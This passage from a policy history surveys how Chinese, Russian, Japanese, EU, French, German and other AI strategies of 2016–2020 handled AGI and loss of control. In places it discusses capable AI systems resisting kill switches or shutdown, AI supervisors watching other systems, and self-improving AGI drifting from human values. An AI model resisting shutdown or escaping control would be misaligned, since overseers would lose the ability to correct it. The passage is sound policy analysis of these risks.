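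Specialists disagree about whether 通用人工智能 means AGI. The translator of CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* preferred "general purpose AI", arguing that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of the same Georgetown centre, disagreed in an interview that Kuo published in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They also noted that Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept.

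Whether a system counts as AGI depends on what it can do, not on whether it works like human cognition. But "general purpose" can also mean something much weaker than AGI. A program that translates, summarises and labels photographs has several purposes, yet its abilities fall far short of a person's. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council used the same word, 通用, for computer chips and a computing architecture that serve many uses. The Chinese grammar also allows "general" to describe the models, which would make the topic general models of AI instead of models of general AI. DigiChina's translators apparently read it that way. The State Council did not put "AGI" in brackets, so the wording leaves both readings possible.

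Even on the stronger reading, the phrase had little political weight. It is one research topic among dozens, and general AI is absent from the goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* nevertheless treats the phrase as the start of a continuous state effort to build AGI. The paper is inconsistent, since it quotes the phrase from the plan and later states that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. It also counts the plan's call for AI with a strong ability to generalise as evidence of this effort. In machine learning, generalising usually means performing well on examples that were not in the training data. A narrow system can do this, such as a program that recognises cats in photographs it was not trained on.

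Heide gives a more convincing account in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, writing that general AI was not an explicit priority for Chinese policymakers until April 2023, when the Politburo, a group of the country's most senior leaders, called for attention to its development and to preventing risks. The White House's 2016 research plan described building general AI more openly than China's cabinet did in 2017.

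### Brain-inspired and hybrid intelligence

The State Council was more ambitious about other kinds of AI. It wanted major breakthroughs by 2030 in brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能), in which researchers study how the brain encodes, stores and processes information and then build computer models and chips on similar principles. The resulting systems would have common-sense reasoning and "intelligence growth" (智能增长). Common sense was one of the most obvious things narrow AI lacked. For example, a program trained to label pictures of cups could not predict that a cup of tea would spill if it tipped over.

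Brain science and brain-inspired research had official support in China before AI became fashionable. According to Hannas and Chang, a 2016 Chinese government science and technology programme included both among its major projects but did not include AI.

Brain-inspired research could lead to AGI, since the human brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence, but it could also lead only to more energy-efficient chips for tasks such as face recognition. The State Council did not say how far it expected the work to go. In one place DigiChina translated 类脑 as "human-like", which sounds closer to AGI than "brain-inspired" does.

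The boldest phrase in the State Council's plan describes hybrid enhanced intelligence (混合增强智能), whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. A person stays "in the loop" and works with the machine. For example, a doctor with a good diagnostic program may outperform any doctor working alone, even though the program could not run a clinic. The State Council thus aimed to exceed human intelligence, but this did not require a machine that could think for itself across every subject.

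### What "controllable" meant

The State Council's plan promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI (安全、可靠、可控). The word "controllable" (可控) appears three times in the plan, twice for the development of AI and once for its applications. Each time, it refers to the authorities' control over a technology and an industry. None of these passages concerns a machine that resists correction, though out of context the phrase sounds like a precaution against loss of control.

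The surrounding text supports this reading. Before making the promise, the State Council listed the problems it expected: changes in employment, strain on law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. It later told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. This was a much more familiar long-term concern than the one Huw Price had in mind when he asked British MPs for a body that would focus on long-term issues, by which he meant machines that might match or surpass people.

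Its measures addressed these problems. Officials would supervise algorithms from design to use, test and certify systems, make faults traceable, and punish companies that abused data. If a delivery robot injured a pedestrian, investigators could identify the decision that caused the accident and the software's designers, but this would reveal little about whether operators could shut down a far more capable system. In Chinese cybersecurity policy, "secure and controllable" had also often meant technology that did not depend on foreign suppliers.

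Officials could have applied some of the plan's measures to loss of control. The State Council wanted an early-warning mechanism for AI safety and solutions for emergencies in "complex AI scenarios", but it did not describe such an emergency.

The State Council also wanted AI to support military command decisions, and planned a platform to help nuclear power stations operate safely. A narrow system could contribute to a catastrophe in either use. For example, a program might misread sensor data and advise a commander that an attack had begun, and the commander might have minutes to decide whether to believe it. The State Council presented both uses as benefits and did not discuss how they might fail.

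The plan comes closest to discussing AGI risk in its section on law and ethics, which says China would take part in the global governance of AI and strengthen research on major international problems such as "robot alienation" (机器人异化) and safety supervision. In Marxist theory, alienation (异化) happens when something people have made becomes a power over them. Applied to robots, that is quite close to loss of control. But the word can also describe a thing changing into something different or abnormal. The State Council did not define the term or name an institution to do the research.

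### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The fifteen principles cover research, use and governance. The last, on long-term planning, encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and calls for considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature.

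Zeng's group put augmented intelligence in the same sentence as superintelligence and asked for research on the risks of both. Augmented intelligence usually means people and machines thinking together, which is very close to the hybrid enhanced intelligence of the 2017 plan. The State Council had wanted such systems to exceed the human level and had not discussed any special danger in them.

Zeng's group also used "control" differently from the State Council. In one principle, the group asked developers to keep improving the "controllability of AI systems" themselves, along with their reliability. In another, it called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", whereas the State Council had opened its plan with the need to build a first-mover advantage.

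The principles had no legal force. Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* describes the academy as a non-profit research institute backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industrial league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent joined the launch, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Xinhua, the state news agency, attributed the principles to a group of leading institutes and companies, so citing them as Chinese government policy would be wrong. Still, the state's support for the academy suggests that officials did not object to the subject.

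TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) praised the Beijing principles for acknowledging AGI and superintelligence and called them more substantive than the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had just issued, but criticized their lack of concrete steps. The long-term principle, for example, does not specify who should do the research, who should pay for it or what a "strategic design" might be, so a laboratory could endorse it without changing anything.

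An expert committee under the science ministry issued its own principles three weeks later, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) made available in English. This committee was closer to the government. It also called for continuing research on future risks, but it referred to "more advanced" AI and did not mention AGI or superintelligence, perhaps because an official body can more easily approve wording that doesn't commit anyone to a view about AGI.

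The Chinese state supported general AI more directly in 2020, when the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation describes the institute's task as research on "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. The institute is much better evidence of a state-backed AGI goal than one line in a box in 2017. Observers still disagree about how far it reflects national policy, and Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

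### Russia's "universal (strong)" AI

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence by decree on 10 October 2019. Russian officials were much clearer about their interest in AGI than Chinese officials had been. They used the term "universal (strong) artificial intelligence" (универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект) for a system that could, like a person, solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions.

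The strategy's definition of AI is narrower and describes technology that already existed. It covers technology that imitates human cognitive functions and achieves results at least comparable to a person's when performing specific tasks. Unlike the Lords report, which dropped AGI at the definition stage, the strategy keeps it as a research goal. It separately defines "promising methods", whose purposes include developing universal AI.

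Basic research would include algorithms that teach themselves, adapt to new tasks and break complicated problems into parts without help. These abilities separate general from narrow systems. A program would have all three if it could take the instruction "open a bakery", work out that it needed premises, staff and flour, and then learn how to find each.

The strategy described the creation of universal AI as a complex scientific and technical problem whose solution could bring negative consequences as well as positive changes. It attributed the negative consequences to the social and technological changes that accompany AI. This wording is broad enough to include catastrophe, but it fits unemployment at least as well. The strategy did not mention extinction or a machine that its operators could not stop.

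The strategy bans the use of AI to harm people deliberately and calls for officials to prevent and reduce the risks of its use. The ban would not help if a system caused harm while pursuing a goal that its designers had specified badly, which was the case that worried Russell and Bostrom. The strategy also notes that people often cannot understand how AI reaches its results, but it treats this mainly as a reason for the public's low trust in AI. This opacity could also keep engineers from noticing in time that a universal system was pursuing the wrong goal.

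Russia made AGI a research aim and admitted that success might have bad effects, but it planned no special precautions for the stronger systems. Putin had sounded more worried in September 2017, when he told students that AI brought threats that were hard to predict. In the same speech, he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

### Japan and South Korea

Japanese advisers wrote the most practical passage on controlling AI in any first-wave text from Asia. In 2016 an expert group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications examined scenarios in which AI and robots could cause harm, and listed loss of control as a risk separate from accidents and crime. In July 2017 its successor published draft guidelines for AI developers, which Japan offered to other countries as a basis for discussion.

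One of the nine principles reads "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems." The comments below it explain what that would involve:

- Developers would test a system before release in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a sandbox, which is a computing environment cut off from other systems.
- People, or other AI systems that they trusted, would supervise it and give warnings.
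- They would check that they could shut the system down, disconnect it from networks or repair it.

The Japanese panel asked developers to consider monitoring and confinement in their current work, which is the kind of control that matters for AGI. The White House's research plan had asked for similar measures as long-term research. The panel had mainly narrow AI in mind, but worded its definition so that it could extend to autonomous and general AI if these arrived. It therefore neither excluded AGI nor forecast when it would arrive.

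The suggested AI supervisor could watch another system continuously and react faster than people. But it would have to be trustworthy, and a supervisor built with the same methods as the system it watches may have the same faults. The panel did not explain how developers would establish that a supervisor was trustworthy. It asked only that they "pay attention", and only as far as the technology allowed. The guidelines were voluntary, and Japan never turned the draft into law.

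Japan's *AI Strategy 2019* emphasised education and included a target of training 250,000 people a year to apply AI in their own fields. The government's "moonshot" research programme had aims closer to AGI. In January 2020, a government council set a goal of creating AI and robots by 2050 that learn and act by themselves and develop alongside people. The goals included a system that would make scientific discoveries on its own. Such a system would need advanced planning and reasoning, though it might still be useless outside the natural sciences.

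In December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul, South Korea's government released a plan that it presented as preparation for a fourth industrial revolution. The national strategy of December 2019 set three main targets for 2030: ranking third in the world for digital competitiveness, gaining up to 455 trillion won in economic benefits from AI, and entering the top ten countries for quality of life. None of these targets depended on AGI or concerned its risks.

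South Korea made its clearest statement a year later, in its national AI ethics standards of December 2020. The standards state that they do not assume the existence of strong AI, which they describe as sentient, self-aware and capable of really thinking. Because this definition repeats the old confusion of general intelligence with consciousness, it excludes only machines with minds.

### India, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates

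NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, defined general AI and superintelligence in its June 2018 strategy and added that machines might never surpass human intelligence. It then discussed health care, farming, education, cities and transport.

Canada's strategy of March 2017 was a C$125 million programme in the federal budget. Its four stated goals did not mention AGI. They were to train and attract more researchers, link the research centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, lead thinking on the economic, ethical and legal effects of AI, and support a national research community. The third goal allowed for work on long-term risk but did not require it.

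Australia's eight AI ethics principles of November 2019 do not mention AGI. Under the safety principle, systems should reliably "operate in accordance with their intended purpose", which would also be a sensible requirement for AGI.

Singapore built its November 2019 strategy around five national projects that use narrow AI, in freight, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance.

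The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in October 2017 and launched a federal strategy meant to improve government services and sectors such as transport, health and energy. In January 2019 Smart Dubai, the agency responsible for the city's digital services, published AI principles that named both AGI and superintelligence. The agency called for governance models for both and said that, if developed, they should serve humanity as a whole. It also called for identifying and planning for the long-term risks of AI.

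Smart Dubai went further than the White House's research plan on recursive self-improvement. It said that developers should disclose such work, and that people should monitor it closely and control its risks. The White House plan had asked scientists to study the safety of these systems, but had not asked developers to disclose that they were building one. Disclosure would matter because a government cannot check the safety of a project it does not know about.

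Another Dubai principle is that AI systems should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive" people. The House of Lords committee had used almost the same words nine months earlier, but to say that nobody should give AI such a power. The Dubai wording is stronger because it also covers a system that acquires the power by itself. The principle was voluntary, like the committee's code, and Smart Dubai, a city agency, had no authority over the laboratories in San Francisco and London where the leading attempts to build AGI were under way.

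## The European Union and its member states, 2017–2020

Some members of the European Parliament and of the European Commission's expert group drafted clear warnings about machines more intelligent than people. Their colleagues cut these warnings down before the final versions, in the Parliament in 2017 and in the expert group in 2019.

### A warning that Parliament shortened

In 2016 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee was working on a resolution about who should pay when a robot causes damage. Its lead author, Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg, raised a much larger worry in the recitals, which open a resolution by giving the reasons for it. In *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare for this, they might lose control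 of what they had created, and perhaps also the ability to decide their own future and "ensure the survival of the species".

Delvaux's draft, which appeared on 31 May 2016, presented the danger as a possibility and a reason to prepare. More than four months later, the White House described much the same danger but discounted it.

The committee removed most of this, including the timeframe of a few decades and the references to loss of control and extinction. In the version it sent to the full Parliament, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the recital mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term".

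Members gave no reason in the text for removing the most extravagant fear, but their other edits suggest one. They twice added that Europe should not stifle innovation, and they also removed the most extravagant hope, Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity". These changes look more like a general toning-down than a considered verdict on AGI.

The same members nevertheless asked for more work on long-term risk than Delvaux had. Delvaux's draft proposed research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, to find out what the real risks of robots were. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which members adopted on 16 February, instead called for research into possible long-term risks and for a public dialogue as soon as possible. It also demanded that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Because Parliament had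 deleted the danger that justified these measures, an official who read only the final text could reasonably assume that the long-term risks were things like unemployment.

Read literally, the demand for control is very strict, since nobody knew how to guarantee control of a machine more capable than its operators. The surrounding provisions are much milder. One says that robots should complement people instead of replacing them, and another concerns children and elderly people who grow attached to robots. Under a model licence in the annex, designers should build in kill switches, but the licence is voluntary.

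Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots, which might have helped officials see what companies were building. But its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support". A program running in a data centre might not have qualified, although the leading attempts to build AGI consisted mainly of software.

The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The Commission did not have to follow it but had to explain any refusal. Between the committee stage and the final vote, members removed a passage on taxing robots' work. They left the sentence on machines surpassing people unchanged, perhaps because earlier changes had left little in it to object to.

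### The Economic and Social Committee and the Commission's strategy

The European Economic and Social Committee, through which employers, trade unions and other groups advise the EU, adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017. It listed eleven areas in which AI raised concerns for society, including safety, privacy, work and warfare. The last was superintelligence, on which the committee cited Hawking's warning and some experts' proposal for a kill switch. The committee called its general approach "human-in-command", meaning that machines would remain machines and people would always keep control of them.

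This was a clearer acknowledgement of the subject than Parliament's, but the remedy was weak. A kill switch helps only if the system does not resist its use, and Russell and colleagues had already explained why a capable system might resist it.

In October 2017 the leaders of the member states asked the Commission for a European approach to AI, as Smuha recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission responded in April 2018 with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a plan to raise investment, prepare people for social and economic change, and secure a suitable ethical and legal framework. The benefits the Commission had in mind were those of narrow AI. A summary by the think tank cep, also titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, lists faster medical diagnoses, safer transport, lower use of energy and pesticides, and robots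 for repetitive or dangerous jobs.

The Commission's definition of AI was broad enough to include AGI. It covered systems that behave intelligently by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. A specific goal can involve many different tasks. Running a hospital well is one such goal, and a machine that could do it would be close to AGI. The people the Commission appointed to write its ethics guidelines therefore had to consider whether EU policymakers should worry about AGI.

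### The expert group's draft of December 2018

The Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its members included Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association. Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them.

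Two members had a record of concern about long-term risk. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose *EU ethics guidelines published* mentions his membership. Metzinger had lectured at the European Parliament in October 2017 on the need for a global AI charter. Parliament printed the lecture in the collection *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, as he notes in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*.

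The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had six months to produce its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), most of which concerns privacy, bias, transparency and similar matters. A short passage on pages 12 and 13, headed "Potential longer-term concerns", opens with a warning that it had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on it.

The argument of the passage runs as follows:

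1. All current AI works in particular domains and needs skilled people to specify its targets.
2. Over a longer period, however, one can identify critical concerns, which are speculative by nature.
3. Their probability may be very low from today's perspective, but the harm could in some cases be very high.
4. An approach based on risk therefore means keeping them in view and spending resources on reducing the uncertainty about them.

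The drafters gave three examples and explained each in a note. One was artificial consciousness, which they feared could create large amounts of suffering in machines and which they said laboratories in France, Japan and the United States already aimed to build. Another was artificial moral agents, systems that make their own moral judgements and act on them. Such systems might make it hard to hold people responsible for what happens.

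The remaining example was an AGI that improves itself without supervision by designing ever more powerful successors. Such a system might drift away from human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would ensure that the values survived each redesign. If each redesign had a 99 percent chance of leaving the values intact, the chance that they would survive a hundred redesigns would be only about 37 percent. The American research plan of 2016 had asked for research on the same problem but had not explained what might go wrong.

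Step 3 is hard to reconcile with the draft's own footnotes, in which the drafters compared long-term risks to "black swans", events so rare that scientific methods cannot compute their probability. If nobody can compute the probability, the drafters could not be sure that it was very low, so their claim depends heavily on the word "may".

Their conclusion is still a good one, because finding out more is most valuable when the odds are unclear. If a disaster would cost €1 trillion and estimates of its probability range from one in a million to one in a hundred, the expected loss is between €1 million and €10 billion. A €100 million programme that would prevent the disaster is well worth funding at the higher figure but not at the lower one. Spending a few million euros on research to narrow the range would be easy to justify, even to a government that thought the lower figure more likely.

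Mentioning AGI in the same sentence as conscious machines was probably a tactical mistake. A system can escape control without being conscious, and people who considered machine consciousness absurd now had a reason to reject the whole passage.

### The consultation

The group took public comments from 18 December 2018 to 1 February 2019 and specifically asked for views on the longer-term passage. More than 500 people and organisations replied. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, calls the treatment of AGI and artificial moral agents the most blatant example of contradictory feedback, because some respondents wanted these concerns in the guidelines and others wanted them left out.

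Respondents came from both ends of the debate. Avin and Belfield, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent a *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted faster adoption of AI, sent *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Center objected to the draft's overall negative tone, which it thought would put students off careers in AI and encourage "alarmists to delay progress". It asked the group to separate speculative concerns from proven ones, and complained that the glossary did not distinguish narrow AI from strong AI.

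The drafters had already met the think tank's request about speculation where long-term risk was concerned, since they had explicitly called those concerns speculative. The think tank's point about definitions was fair, because readers could not have learned from the glossary that the footnotes on AGI concerned a kind of system that did not yet exist. The group did draw this distinction in a companion paper on the definition of AI, where it described general AI as a system able to do most things that people can and listed common-sense reasoning among the missing abilities.

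### What survived in April 2019

The group published its final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The group kept a passage on longer-term concerns near the end of the document but made it shorter and much vaguer.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Works in particular domains | Almost the same sentence |
| Status of the concerns | People can identify them, though they are speculative | People can hypothesise them |
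| Odds and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| Examples | Consciousness, moral agents and self-improving AGI, in the main text | AGI, consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence, in a footnote |
| How AGI might go wrong | A note on the loss of human values during self-improvement | Nothing |
| Disagreement | Members had not agreed and wanted advice | Some members see these as long-term concerns, many others think them unrealistic |
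| Response | Keep in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep in view and assess regularly |

The most important change for understanding the risk is the loss of the note on self-improvement, because the final text reports that some experts worry about AGI without explaining why. For policy, the change in the last row matters more. Investing in reducing uncertainty requires spending money, while "regular assessments" might require only a meeting, and the group did not say who should carry them out or how often. The White House had at least assigned its milestones to a particular subcommittee.

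The final wording drops the draft's suggestion that the probability was very low, but it is more dismissive overall because the footnote states that many experts think the whole subject unrealistic. The group adopted its text by consensus and did not vote on the passage, so the words "some" and "many" are better read as a compromise over wording than as a measure of opinion.

Elsewhere the group gave developers a long list of questions for checking their systems. For systems that learn or act autonomously, one question was whether developers had provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. This is useful advice for a factory robot, but for AGI a stop button has the same weakness as the kill switch.

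### Who argued for and against the passage

Klöver and Fanta interviewed members for *No red lines* and reported that Metzinger and others had defended the section. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but did not think this was a reason to ignore them. Virginia Dignum, a specialist in AI ethics, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, reportedly threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. A few sentences of the section remained in the main text, so Klöver and Fanta exaggerate when they state that it "disappeared completely" except for the footnote.

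Smuha's account also indicates that long-term risks were contentious. They caused more discussion than any other subject, and members were still debating them in the last hour of their last meeting, on 19 March 2019. Most members accepted that someone should assess these risks, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents belonged among them.

The consensus rule helps to explain the result. Smuha presents it as a protection that stopped any camp from imposing its views, but it also gave a lot of power to any member willing to resign. The Commission would have been badly embarrassed if two prominent ethicists had resigned from a group writing ethics guidelines, but not by a vague paragraph. Each member had the right to publish a dissenting opinion, but none did, and Metzinger and Tallinn signed with the rest.

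In slides for a European Parliament panel on the day the final meeting ended, Metzinger listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the "unsolved issues" and called the guidelines short-sighted and dominated by industry. In an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that April, he described them as a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quoted his complaint that the real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also had a stake in the matter because he and Metzinger had prepared text late in the process that the group did not use.

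The article's main charge was "ethics washing", meaning that companies encourage long ethical debates to delay binding rules. There is good evidence for this on another subject, the "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to define these, and they proposed several, including the scoring of citizens and research on autonomous weapons. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members pressed until the term "red lines" was removed from the document.

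The charge fits the passage on AGI less well. The two members who reportedly threatened to resign over it were academics, and Smuha writes that opinions on AGI often did not follow the division between industry, universities and civil society. Smuha had worked for the Commission and was defending the process, but a coordinator would know the facts on this point. Companies may have been glad to see the passage shrink, but they do not seem to have needed to shrink it themselves, because ethicists disagreed about whether discussing AGI helped or harmed their field. A page on conscious machines could make the other pages look less serious to people working on biased software.

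The experts' guidelines did not bind the Commission. On the day they appeared, the Commission welcomed them in its policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It reported that people had liked the practical nature of the draft, in which long-term risk was the least practical topic.

### The white paper of February 2020

A new Commission under Ursula von der Leyen published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020, as a step towards legislation. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI. An application would generally count as high-risk if serious harm was likely both in its sector, such as health care or transport, and from the way it was used there.

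This scheme suits narrow AI, because a program that reads X-rays belongs to health care and a program that steers lorries belongs to transport. It fits AGI poorly, because AGI would by definition work in every sector. It also takes effect when someone puts a system to use, but people might lose control of a very capable system earlier, while its developers were still training or testing it and it belonged to no sector. The EU later added rules for general-purpose models in its AI Act.

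Two months later, Metzinger and another member of the expert group, Mark Coeckelbergh, criticized the white paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They supported the plan to check risky systems before sale but saw no good reason to single out sectors, since successful software tends to move from one use to another and its risks change over time. They also complained that the Commission had not consulted the expert group, had ignored autonomous weapons and dropped the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics.

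Their list of omissions does not include AGI, which Metzinger had named among the unsolved issues a year earlier. He may have kept the space for demands the Commission might grant, or he may have thought the argument was already lost.

### France

The French parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment reported on AI in March 2017. The deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, who wrote the report, called for AI that was controlled, useful and "demystified", and they counted the technological singularity among the myths. They concluded that superintelligence was not a risk in the short or medium term. They were uncertain whether the threat was real in the long term, and treated claims that it was imminent as fantasy.

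De Ganay and Gillot discounted superintelligence explicitly but carefully, rejecting the dates that famous people had predicted for it without ruling it out. Their uncertainty about the long term could have supported some research on controlling such systems, by the same reasoning as Russell's comparison with fire insurance. But their first recommendation was to avoid overly heavy legal constraints on AI research.

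Villani's report to the prime minister followed in March 2018. In the chapter on ethics, Villani and his team set aside existential threats to humanity as purely speculative and discussed algorithms that already affected people's daily lives. They gave little argument beyond the word "speculative", whereas De Ganay and Gillot had given reasons for doubting that superintelligence was imminent. The report's main proposals concerned data, research and four areas of application: health, the environment, transport and defence. The next day, President Emmanuel Macron adopted much of the programme and promised €1.5 billion for it.

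### Germany

In its AI strategy of November 2018, the German federal government wrote that AI researchers fell into two camps. Supporters of "strong" AI believe that machines can match or exceed people's intellectual abilities. "Weak" AI focuses on solving particular practical problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government said its strategy followed the "weak" position because it wanted to use AI to solve practical problems.

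This is a clear example of exclusion by definition. The government defined strong AI sensibly, by ability and without reference to consciousness, and then planned only for other kinds of AI, with about €3 billion up to 2025 for research, new professorships and help for businesses. It did not call strong AI impossible, distant or harmless.

The choice to focus on weak AI made sense for German industry, which had more use for better machine tools than for an artificial scientist. But it could not protect Germany from AI built elsewhere. A country without nuclear reactors can still be harmed by an accident in a neighbouring one, and a German factory running only weak AI would be no safer if an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of a strong system.

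The distinction between strong and weak AI is also unclear, because the government described strong AI by what it can do and weak AI by what people want it for. A system that could solve almost any practical problem would count as both. The government noted that weak systems can optimise themselves. A company could therefore move step by step from weak to strong AI without leaving the scope of the strategy, and officials who relied on the definition would have had no obvious point at which to reconsider.

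The Bundestag, the German parliament, had a good opportunity to reopen the question in 2018, when it set up an inquiry commission on AI with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. The commission worked for two years and delivered a report of about 800 pages in October 2020. It divided much of its work among six project groups, on the economy, the state, health, work and education, transport, and the media. None of the groups was devoted to AGI or long-term risk. In December 2020 the government updated its strategy and raised the planned spending to €5 billion.

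### The Nordic countries, the Netherlands and Estonia

Governments in smaller countries mostly wrote about using AI well. In *Good AI for Good* (2022), Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum searched ten AI documents, including the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian, Swedish and German strategies, for words connected with the United Nations' development goals. Education, decent work and cities were among the most common themes. Dignum, who had reportedly opposed the passage on AGI three years earlier, and her co-authors noted that such a search finds only the terms its designers have thought of. The same limitation applies to any search for AGI.

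The definitions these governments chose differ in how much room they leave for AGI:

- Finland's working group wrote in 2017 of systems that learn and make decisions in almost the same way as people, which could describe AGI better than it describes a spam filter.
- Sweden, in its national approach of May 2018, aimed to lead the world in making use of AI's opportunities and observed that there was no generally accepted definition of AI.
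- Denmark's strategy of March 2019 described algorithms that find patterns in data, and noted that the great majority of such systems perform specific tasks in limited areas.
- The Netherlands took over the Commission's definition in October 2019, and with it the phrase about achieving specific goals.
- Norway, which is outside the EU, defined AI in January 2020 as systems that interpret data and act on it to reach a given goal, and built its ethical principles on the expert group's seven requirements.

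Unlike the German definition, none of these rules out AGI. The Danish one comes closest, but "the great majority" allows exceptions. These differences mean little, since officials generally wrote such definitions to cover products already on the market.

Estonian officials planned to use dozens of AI applications in public services, and in 2019 they called each one a "kratt", after a servant in Estonian folklore that its owner makes out of hay and old household tools. In the stories, a kratt does whatever its owner orders, but it becomes dangerous to its owner if it runs out of work.

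## How often the strategies mentioned AGI or catastrophic risk

Researchers have compared hundreds of AI strategies and ethics guidelines, but none of the main comparisons gives a reliable count of how many mention AGI or catastrophic risk. Most of the researchers did not consider either worth a category, so their results are little help in judging whether the documents discuss them. The few who did look found that drafters rarely raised the subject and mostly played it down when they did.

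### Studies that looked for the subject

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence. It analysed 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 54 of them, and companies and non-governmental organisations issued the rest. National strategies qualified if they discussed ethics at some length. Two researchers separately scored each document on 25 topics, with 0 for absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. They then spent more than 40 hours reconciling their scores.

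AGI and existential threats was among the six topics that received the least attention, along with misinformation and cultural sensitivity. Schiff and colleagues add that the documents that discussed it largely called the concerns uncertain or unrealistic, and therefore not a current priority. The White House, the House of Lords committee and Villani had all taken roughly this position.

The ranking uses average scores, which combine how many documents mentioned a topic with how fully they discussed it. In a set of 100 documents, an average of 0.3 could come from 30 passing mentions or from 15 substantive discussions. The scores also don't measure attitude, so two pages explaining why superintelligence should not drive policy would score 2, the same as two pages calling for a treaty. When a document had several versions, Schiff and colleagues kept only the latest, so the EU expert group's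 final guidelines would replace its draft, which had explained how a self-improving AGI might lose human values.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, used a computer to search 27 sets of AI principles, four of which they classed as governmental, for keywords on ten topics. The keywords for AGI were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". A program then expanded the keyword lists with words that news articles use in similar ways. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained at least one match. Most of the 27 did not cover AGI or superintelligence.

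Japan's draft guidelines for developers, one of the four governmental texts, show a weakness of this method. Their principle on controllability is directly relevant to loss of control, but Zeng and colleagues listed "controllability" as a keyword for safety, so the word would not have counted towards AGI.

The researchers who measured this gap also recommended "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence. Five months later, the Beijing AI Principles used almost the same phrase. One of the researchers, Yi Zeng, had led the drafting of the principles.

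*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. One reviewer classified each document as concerned with short-term problems, long-term problems or both. The long-term class covered sentient AI, misaligned AGI and existential risk. The class for "both" covered existential risk together with job losses, environmental damage and outdated schools. A document about job losses would be put in the same class as one about extinction, so the size of that class can't be used to count the documents that discussed AGI.

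### A mistaken report of absence

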